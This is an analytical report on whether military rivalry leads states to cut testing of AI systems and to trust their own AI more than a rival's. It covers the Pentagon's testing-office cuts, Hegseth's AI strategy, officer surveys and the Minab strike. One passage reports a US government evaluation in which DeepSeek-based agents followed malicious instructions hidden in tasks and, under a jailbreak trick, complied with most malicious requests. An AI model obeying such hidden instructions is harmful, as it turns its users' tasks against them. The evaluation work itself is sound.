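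Submarines are a good example of what this interest can achieve. Scharre notes that the American submarine fleet has an extremely low accident rate thanks to strict procedures, while the Soviet and later Russian fleet has had a much higher rate. Both fleets took part in the same Cold War rivalry, so competition did not determine how careful they were. But submarines are unusual, and armed forces generally treat some accidents as part of the job. Accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American service members from 2006 to 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. CNAS acknowledges the strong bureaucratic interest in reliable systems, but thinks armed forces arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind.

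A failure can also give the rival an advantage. The worked example leaves this out because its disasters hurt both sides equally. Suppose instead that a failed system harms only the state that fielded it and the other side wins. With the same probabilities, the state would win 51.2% of the time if it tested and 56% if it did not, so it would still skip the tests. It would test if its untested system failed more than 28% of the time, however much it hated the rival. Self-interest therefore protects well against systems the state knows are terrible, but less well against systems that usually work.

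A state can also rationally trust its own AI somewhat more than an enemy's, because it can test its own system and usually cannot test the enemy's. Suppose that half of all new systems fail 2% of the time and the other half fail 20% of the time. If a state's own system passes ten realistic tests in a row, the chance that it is one of the more reliable ones rises from 50% to about 88%. By the same standard, the state's estimate for the rival's system should stay at 50%, because it knows nothing about that system.

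The defence works only if the state has run the tests. A government that skips them to save time is back at 50% for both systems, so it can't cite better knowledge as a reason to trust its own. If officials saw an equally good record for the rival's system, they could still reasonably discount it a little, since the rival may have staged the tests or left out the failures.

Algorithm aversion also works against hasty adoption. Horowitz expects people to be overconfident in a new technology at first, then to enter a "trust gap" in which they trust it less than it deserves, and finally to trust it about as much as it deserves. During the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating and breech-loading rifles that were ready for use. More recently, soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones that could do the same job. The Israeli personnel who resisted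 advice from a copied targeting system may have been in a similar trust gap.

But being reluctant to use a system is different from scrutinizing it. A soldier who ignores a targeting tool doesn't find its faults, and an agency can be both slow and careless. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet Scharre points out that it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's head of acquisition later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

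### When is the pressure strongest?

States that believe they are in a race to develop military AI may compete by cutting tests, which Scharre calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. They can also face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Neither problem requires an arms race as Michael Wallace defined it in 1979, in which two or more rivals increase military spending by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4% or 5%. Scharre argues that the competition in military AI doesn't meet that definition. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, though those figures are old and the label may fit better now. Governments can cut tests without spending more, so modest budgets don't show that they are being cautious.

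Horowitz argues that the pressure depends heavily on nuclear security. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first strike for it to retaliate. The more confident a state is in this capability, the less reason it has to put unreliable AI into its nuclear forces to gain speed. In the worked example, a secure second strike would raise x, because losing an AI race is less frightening if the winner still can't attack safely. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders within minutes might accept a faster system that it knows is less reliable.

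Horowitz notes that the United States planned its B-21 bomber with a crew, partly because of its nuclear role, while Russia has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be relatively tempted by automation. This pattern fits the idea that states with vulnerable nuclear forces are more drawn to automation. But he also suggests that autocratic rulers may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers, which would explain Russia and North Korea equally well. Democracies with vulnerable nuclear forces and autocracies with secure ones would be a better test. Horowitz says the evidence on AI in nuclear forces is still too limited to settle such questions.

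### What each account predicts

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about what officials believe and when they cut tests:

| Explanation | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing | Officials know the risks and cut tests anyway, especially when a rival seems close. They restore the tests when the rivalry eases. |
| Misplaced trust | Officials expect far fewer failures than later use reveals. They add tests when they learn the true rate, even if the rivalry continues. |
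| Asymmetric trust | Officials who see identical test records rate a system as more reliable when their own state built it, even after assurances that both records are genuine. |
| Agencies' and contractors' interests | Programmes cut tests near budget and production deadlines, whether or not a rival is close. |
| Nuclear insecurity | States that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike accept less reliable AI in their nuclear forces than secure states do. |
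| Commanders' interest in weapons that work | Tests stay strict or become stricter as competition grows, and unreliable systems arrive late or not at all. |

Several of these explanations could account equally well for a cut in a testing budget. Even if a state examined a rival's AI more harshly than its own, that would not show that it trusts its own more, since intelligence agencies are meant to look for threats while weapons programmes are meant to deliver weapons. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need evidence of what officials believed about the risk when they decided to go ahead.

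## Is there evidence that states examine their own AI less than an adversary's?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether officials examine their own state's AI less strictly than a rival's. In the closest experiment, members of the American public rated a chatbot as equally competent whether they thought it was American or Chinese. The indirect evidence is mostly about the United States, where the Pentagon has called some testing an obstacle and has cut the office that oversees its weapons tests. Those decisions lowered scrutiny of American systems, but they don't show that American officials trust their own AI more than China's.

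### What a direct test would need

To test this, researchers would have to show officials the same AI system with the same test record and change only its owner. They would need to measure belief by asking how reliable the officials thought the system was, and scrutiny by asking how much checking they would want before acting on its output.

The test would also have to separate doubts about a system's reliability from fears of spying or sabotage. A Chinese-made system could work perfectly and still send data to Beijing, so an American official who wanted extra checks on it might be prudent. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about systems that each state runs for itself. American officers could read about a missile-warning system that gave two false alarms in 1,000 trials, and estimate how likely it was to give another in a crisis. Half would read that the system was American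 and half that it was Chinese. China has no reason to sabotage its own warning system, so a gap between the two groups' estimates would be much better evidence of asymmetric trust.

### One chatbot, two nationalities

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) came closest to this design in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They told 403 American adults about a new chatbot, called either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot, then debated it for three rounds on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against their position.

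Labelling the chatbot Chinese or American made no measurable difference to how competent people thought it was. They trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions less, but the effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved an average of ten points towards the chatbot's position, with no significant difference between the two labels. They also offered no more counterarguments to the Chinese chatbot than to the American one.

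Counterarguing is the closest measure of scrutiny in these experiments, so this result is evidence against the idea that people automatically examine a rival's AI more strictly. The researchers excluded people who couldn't remember the chatbot's name and country, so inattention doesn't explain the result. But the participants were members of the public discussing matters of opinion, with no records to check and nothing at stake. The study also couldn't reliably detect differences much smaller than the one it found in trust.

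In China, *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) found a pattern closer to asymmetric trust. It surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and asked about the Chinese model DeepSeek and about ChatGPT. People with more trust in institutions felt a stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably. This advantage was weaker among people with less trust in institutions. However, DeepSeek may have served some of these users better than ChatGPT did, and the survey can't separate that experience from loyalty to a Chinese product.

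Other experiments on military AI varied something besides who owned the system. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries to examine whether support depends on how lethal and how automated a system is.

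### What rivalry does to public opinion

Rivalry makes Americans more willing to build AI weapons. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 39% supported developing them, but 53% did if another country was doing so, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). An earlier survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar rise, from 30% to 45%.

People who want a weapon because a rival has one can still want it tested. Gallup also found majorities in favour of independent expert testing of AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Race rhetoric may also be less persuasive than its users hope. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older survey experiment, found that a message urging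 the United States to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views, while a warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for more military AI.

These polls are therefore, at most, evidence of haste among the public. Officials may respond differently to the same pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies deliberately use the race with China to argue for light regulation at home. If so, their rhetoric shows how they justify less scrutiny but not whether they believe American AI is safe.

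### Do officers trust AI more when a rival has it?

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a related survey of senior American officers. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read nine short scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including its precision, how many civilians died and which other country had adopted it. The officers rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings.

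This method, called a conjoint experiment, estimates how much each attribute changes trust when everything else varies at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main effects were:

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest | −0.31 |
| The highest precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
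| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| China or Russia instead of a partner also using the technology | No significant effect |

Lushenko had predicted that officers would trust the AI more if an adversary was using it too, but they did not. Some officers gave a reason to trust it less, saying that China might have developed countermeasures to a technology it had already adopted. The survey's roughly 800 ratings were split across six countries, or about 130 each, so it could have missed a small effect.

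The result counts against the idea that rivalry makes officers trust AI more. The study didn't test whether they would trust a Chinese system less, because the AI belonged to the US Army in every scenario. It also measured what officers said about trust, and Skitka's students showed that people can follow a machine they doubt.

Outside oversight raised the officers' trust by almost the same amount whether the regulation was American (average trust of 0.66) or international (0.67). The officers apparently cared much more that somebody had checked the system than about who had. That is sensible if the checks are good, but the officers learned from the survey only that regulation existed. An officer who assumes that a system has been tested thoroughly may trust it too much if testing has become less thorough.

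Younger officers may also demand less of AI. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets from university officer-training programmes. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed a lot to the mission.

### Speed as American policy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. He also ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

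Hegseth included test and evaluation in a list of "blockers" and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting would count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

A month is long enough for some tests but not for others. If a new model makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 tasks, testers would need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Software can put that many written questions to a model in a day. But to find out whether tired officers would catch the error, testers would have to run 100 realistic exercises with people every day for a month.

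The strategy has a reasonable defence. Hegseth called for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from users within days. That would address a problem Ding partly blamed for the Patriot and Vincennes disasters, which was that users were consulted too late. A two-year test of a commercial model would also finish after the model had gone out of use.

But users can report only the errors they notice, and people with automation bias miss many of them. Hegseth also said that future funding should depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps the mission. A tool that people trust too much could score well on both measures, because they would use it constantly and rarely complain.

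The strategy is strong evidence that officials were in a hurry and meant to reduce some kinds of scrutiny, but weaker evidence that they trusted the technology too much. Hegseth wrote that the newest models were getting "smarter and more robust every day", but he also told people to accept imperfect alignment, so he knew the technology had faults. That fits a fear of losing a race better than it fits blind trust. The strategy also sets no standard for judging China's AI, so it can't show that American officials judge the two countries' AI differently.

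### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in combat or in trials. Its staff check whether the armed services test weapons realistically, and report to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant work that made it harder to get the best systems to the troops quickly (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

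Members of Congress who oppose the reorganisation wrote in a letter that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76% (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office actually had 82 civilians, which would make the cut 63%. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, but there are now nearly six programmes for each civilian post, up from about two.

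*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), acknowledges that the changes simplified some processes but concludes that they reduced the testing office's ability to oversee tests. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months. The staff had reason to object to losing colleagues, but the numbers support their account.

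Some of the effects are likely to be greatest in the fast-moving programmes where AI is common. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for developing and fielding weapons, according to the letter. Staff feared that the armed services might use this route to avoid tests. Outsiders can also see less, because the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Congress had ordered a report on the effects of the cuts, but the office missed the deadline and had still not delivered it by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

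This is the best-documented case of lower scrutiny, but it concerns all kinds of weapons, not just AI. It doesn't show that officials came to trust those weapons more, or that rivalry caused the cuts, since Hegseth also justified them as a way to save money. The Pentagon cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm in the same year, which suggests a broader dislike of internal checks.

### Testing Chinese models and American ones

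In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

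The comparison figures came from CAISI running the same tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so on these measures it examined both countries' AI equally. Its choice of measures was less even, because it checked how often each model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives but did not do the same for the American government's preferred narratives.

CAISI also tests American models in cooperation with the companies that make them. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. The government thus publicised the Chinese models' weaknesses but privately helped an American company fix its own. The main difference may have been in what the government did with the results, so its published criticisms alone don't show that it examined American AI less. Anyone can also download and test DeepSeek's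 models without permission, which is not true of most leading American models.

None of this shows how well the Pentagon tests the models it buys. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the American government. Several wrote that the government had no independent way to verify how AI systems behave before using them for critical work. The researchers conclude that officials must take claims about AI's capabilities "on faith rather than measurement".

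That would be a serious gap in scrutiny, though the researchers don't say how many people raised it. The respondents did not agree that officials trust AI too much, and some thought officials overestimated it in some areas and underestimated it in others. Slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on what holds back military AI, and one respondent complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". The researchers did not ask anyone to compare American testing with testing of a rival's systems.

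### A domestic supplier under suspicion

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because the US government severely scrutinized an American AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Hegseth's January strategy had already called for models free from company policies that limited lawful military uses, and for contracts allowing "any lawful use". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Washington has usually reserved for foreign companies.

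The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, because a commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier might change or restrict during a war. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument and upheld the designation by two votes to one. But a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

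The case shows that the American government does not automatically trust domestic AI companies. But the government was concerned with who controlled Claude rather than how often Claude was wrong. Claude was part of the Maven targeting system on the first day of the war with Iran, which suggests that its reliability was not the main objection. A government fighting over control could even become less careful about reliability, because the company's limits on autonomous weapons would also have restricted uses in which an unreliable model could kill people.

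Liu's participants also distinguished between an AI's intentions and its competence, trusting the Chinese chatbot's intentions less but rating its competence the same. Officials may likewise examine a foreign or uncooperative supplier more closely for hidden loyalties, but check just as often whether a friendly supplier's product works. The evidence on Anthropic and DeepSeek is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

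### What other countries' experts say

Many Chinese military writers lack confidence in China's AI, which is evidence against the idea that states are generally blind to the faults of their own systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust.

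This is good evidence against simple national overconfidence, but weaker evidence of careful testing. Researchers who describe a problem may be hoping for money to solve it, and the officials who decide what to field may not share their doubts. The Chinese armed forces also often criticise themselves. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, has described their use of slogans such as the "five incapables" to criticise officers' ability to command, and critical articles about AI may partly reflect that habit. American auditors and engineers publish criticism of American weapons too, and Hawley's warnings about Patriot did not stop the Army from relying on it.

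The evidence from Israel concerns its own AI and includes no comparison with an enemy's. Soldiers tended to distrust advice from a copy of a targeting system, yet the army reportedly approved lists from another system, Lavender, after checking only a sample of names. If both accounts are right, superiors didn't check Lavender enough, even though soldiers were too distrustful of the other system.

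Lushenko cites research by Miron and colleagues on senior officers at Britain's staff college, whose attitudes to military AI depended on much the same factors as the Americans' did. The Ministry of Defence said in 2024 that human involvement must be considered "across a system's full lifecycle". The policy is demanding as written, but it doesn't show how strictly British forces test the AI they use.

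There seems to be no comparable public evidence from Russia. Its armed forces may test their AI rigorously in secret or hardly at all, and outsiders who see only the finished weapons would struggle to tell which.

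## What reduces overreliance, and can it survive competition?

In experiments, several remedies have made people less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice. None removed the problem, and researchers have hardly tested any of them on military staff doing their usual work. The most promising remedies make reviewers reach their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice, or give them information the machine did not use. These can take minutes or hours. Someone planning to bomb a building usually has that time, but an air-defence crew may not. Competition therefore threatens some remedies more than others.

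Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown group the causes of automation bias by where someone can intervene: the user, the design of the system, or the organisation around it. Rival states can also act together to reduce only some of the dangers.

### Training people on failures

Instructions to verify made no difference in Skitka's cockpit experiment, but training that explained the two kinds of error cut errors of commission by a third. Letting people experience a failure can also help. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the risk of accepting a wrong one.

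Such training takes time before an engagement but none during it. Its main danger is teaching too much distrust, as one glaring error may have done in Tao's nuclear experiment. If a system errs in 2% of cases, a trainee would need about 500 cases to see ten errors. Trainers therefore have to show failures more often than they happen in practice, and should tell trainees the true rate. They also need to include cases where the machine is right and the trainee's first impression is wrong.

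Soldiers can be wary of AI without turning against it. The West Point cadets, who resisted wrong advice better than civilians, were about twice as likely as the public to worry about AI's dangers. Yet 87.7% of them saw strong benefits in it, compared with 72.5% of the public, according to Defense One.

Training can also go out of date when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated car tended to carry their trust in it over to other systems. Intelligence officers might do the same when the Pentagon replaces one AI model with another, which Hegseth wants done within 30 days of a new model's release. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, but keeping everyone qualified would take a lot of staff time. Two hours of retraining a month for 10,000 users would take 20,000 hours a month, roughly the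 work of 125 full-time staff.

Some proposals would train officers to handle deliberate deception as well as malfunctions. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a course built around a fictional operation, Broken Signal, in which officers have to lead while an enemy disrupts and distorts their information. The course's effect on officers' decisions is not yet known.

### Making the analyst go first

People who write down their own answer first can compare it with the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people nutrition decisions to make with a simulated AI. Some had to answer before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

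That dislike could matter in competitive procurement. Hegseth's AI strategy links future funding to how much people use a tool, so a contractor who adds an effective but irritating safeguard might lose money to one who leaves it out.

Answering before seeing the advice doesn't help much when people can't check it. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and still changed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. A targeting analyst may do better, because they can check the advice against a recent photograph. Analysts could look at the latest images of a random 5% of proposed sites before seeing how the database describes them. At half an hour each, 50 sites out of 1,000 would take 25 hours. But if ten of the 1,000 descriptions were out of date, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Sampling can reveal that a database is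 bad, but it would leave most individual schools unprotected.

Another method is adversarial questioning, which makes analysts look for reasons why the AI could be wrong. A 2026 doctoral dissertation on military cyber-intelligence compared it with alternative scenarios, aids for reasoning about probability, and no remedy. Among the 156 participants, adversarial questioning raised the accuracy of decisions by 13 percentage points over no remedy. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

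This is encouraging because rejecting good advice lowers accuracy, so the participants did not simply become more negative. But each group had only about 39 people, and an effect of 1.3 standard deviations is very large for a change in how people question advice, so a repeat might well find a smaller one. If the questions took five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would add about 83 hours of work, which a staff of 20 could do in half a day.

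### What the screen should show

Reviewers who can see the date and source of the evidence have a chance to notice that it is old. The imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. But commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before that strike, so a date on the screen might not have stopped them. A rule that kept a site off the strike list until somebody had looked at a recent image would be harder to ignore. Commanders could still be allowed to override it, provided their names were recorded.

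Tesla's experience also suggests that alerts alone are a weak safeguard against overreliance. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues report that users could easily ignore the instructions and that it was unclear how well the changes worked. Regulators opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

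Software can also show how confident it is in each recommendation. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that 15 of those are among the 100 in which the system has least confidence. Reviewers who concentrate on those 100 could catch up to three-quarters of the errors without delaying the other 900. But the confidence scores can be wrong too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce confident but wrong answers in another. It gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. A new war is likely to involve a similar change of environment.

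Explanations have worked better against algorithm aversion than against overreliance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports the Israeli experiments with a copied targeting system, in which soldiers were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated this gap, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

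Soldiers like these might make worse decisions if their training only told them to distrust AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations suggesting that people may sometimes give no weight to a decision-support system's advice. But closing the gap in how people treat human and machine advice does not prove that they are judging better, since a good explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

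Labeling the intelligence about the Chinese ship as AI-written would have taken almost no effort, but there is little direct evidence on how well such labels work. In the nine-country aircraft test, people treated human and AI advice fairly similarly, so a label might not change many people's judgments. A link to the evidence would probably help more. An officer who could open the ship's manifest could check the chatbot's claim against it in a few minutes, or at least learn that the manifest was inconclusive. For the same reason, a second source, such as the sensor stations that NORAD's officers consulted in 1979 and 1980, can work better than a second opinion from someone looking at the same screen.

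### What changed after Minab

According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the Minab building several times before the strike without updating its entry in the official target database. The analyst's note about the site was in a tool with no link to that database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual work. Its automated replacement is years late. American doctrine includes an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab.

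Central Command has since tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

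These changes address the right problem. Public information is probably the most valuable of them because it could have contradicted the military's entry for the Minab school. But Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so unless a person does, the old entry may mislead the next planner or another piece of software.

The greater danger is that the checking software will share the error it is supposed to catch, as the outdated databases did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI that reassesses a target using the same outdated record can repeat the mistake much faster.

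Suppose that a share e of targets are wrong, and that a check using fresh evidence catches a share c of those errors. If the check relies on the same faulty source for a share s of the errors, it cannot catch them, and the share of targets left wrong is

e[1 − c(1 − s)]

Suppose again that 1% of the 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, or 130, were wrong. With some invented catch rates, the result would be:

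| Arrangement | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| A person who catches half the errors | 65 |
| An AI check with fresh evidence that catches 90% | 13 |
| The same AI check, but relying on the old record for half the errors | 72 |
| That weaker AI check, plus a person who trusts it and catches only 10% of what is left | 64 |

In the last row, the AI check barely improves on the person working alone, because it makes that person less careful. If the person had stayed as careful as before, only about 36 wrong targets would have remained. Central Command could find out which case applies by planting known errors among the candidates in an exercise and counting how many the software and its users each miss.

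People and AI can detect more together than either does alone when their mistakes differ. In 50 exercises in the same dissertation, human analysts alone detected 46% of adversarial attacks, AI alone detected 39%, and the two together detected 71%. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have detected about 67%. This suggests that the analysts and the AI noticed different things, though a deception in an exercise may be easier to spot than one by a capable intelligence service.

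A good automated check could also save time. Suppose it catches 90% of the 130 wrong entries and mistakenly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 760 of the 13,000 targets. At half an hour each, analysts could examine those in 380 hours, compared with 6,500 hours for every target. But about 85% of the flags would be false alarms, so commanders would soon be tempted to click past them, as they reportedly did with the age warnings in February.

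### Testing before and after purchase

Independent testers have less reason than a contractor or programme manager to overlook a fault. They can also employ a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would. Such testing need not be slow, as OpenAI's quick repair of its ChatGPT agent showed, but it requires enough testers, and Hegseth has cut the Pentagon's testing office. Overseers also seem to pay little attention to automation bias. Only two of the 30 government oversight documents examined in the dissertation explicitly discussed it.

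The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions and gives guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures. Breaking Defense reports that the revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

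The directive focuses on weapons, which leaves open how it applies to systems like Maven. Maven recommends targets to people, who may then attack them with an ordinary missile. A review of the missile would not reveal whether the target list was out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the kill chain, the process from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition in the rules.

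On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues the update is a chance to tighten the directive's definitions, because people routinely confuse different kinds of autonomous system. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. But Trump's memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so a revision could weaken the tests as easily as improve them.

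Senator Ruben Gallego raised that concern in a letter to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including shootings that result from an AI's targeting recommendations. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assigned any specialists in civilian harm to help develop and test these systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting stronger requirements into law in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Under the draft, covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

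Such records could answer open questions about Minab, such as what Maven displayed and who saw it. They would also take commanders almost no time, since software can save them automatically. Realistic tests need more people, but the draft assigns them to the testing office that Hegseth cut, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considers it uncertain whether the Senate version will become law.

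ARI proposes that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to document a system's tests, training data, suitable uses and known failures. Certification at this stage is useful because the government can still choose another product. But a certificate describes only one version in particular conditions. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the Pentagon must either repeat the important tests or rely on a certificate for a version it no longer uses.

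ARI would also require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds could prevent some accidental launches, but it offers hardly any protection against misjudging a target. Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, and the extra 15 seconds gave them no new evidence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

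Reviews after an attack matter because even good tests miss some faults. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, he said, nobody can tell whether AI is making operations better or worse. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

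Pausing all AI-assisted targeting could be very damaging in a major war. It might also encourage an enemy to cause an incident deliberately, a danger Gallego raises about hastily fielded weapons. A narrower rule would be easier to keep. After Minab, for example, Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose latest image was more than a year old, while continuing to attack missile launchers it was watching live. It could also have shared the main lessons with its own targeting staff within days, even if the public report took months.

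### Judging one's own AI as if a rival had built it

To counter asymmetric trust, a state should demand the same evidence before relying on its own AI that it would need to believe the same claim about a rival's. Officials could set the standard of evidence before testing begins. They could then give reviewers the results without saying who built the system, or at least ask them how they would judge the results if the system were Chinese.

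Suppose a defence ministry says its drone software misidentifies no more than 2% of targets, and offers 30 trials without a mistake as proof. Software that misidentifies 9.5% of targets would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 30. To rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence, the ministry would need 149 trials without a mistake. Its analysts should examine claims about their own software as strictly as they would examine claims about a Russian system.

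Researchers do not seem to have tested whether this rule changes officials' decisions. The rule should help most when a government is overconfident, since it would make the missing evidence obvious. It would not stop a government that understands the danger and wants to hurry anyway. It also would not help an officer who defers to a system that has passed every test and then fails in unfamiliar conditions.

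The rule also doesn't specify how high the standard should be. A careless state could satisfy it by accepting everyone's claims on weak evidence. At the other extreme, planners often assume the worst about an enemy's weapons, and if they did the same with their own, they would never field anything. The sensible standard is the proof they would want before letting a rival's system operate near their own forces.

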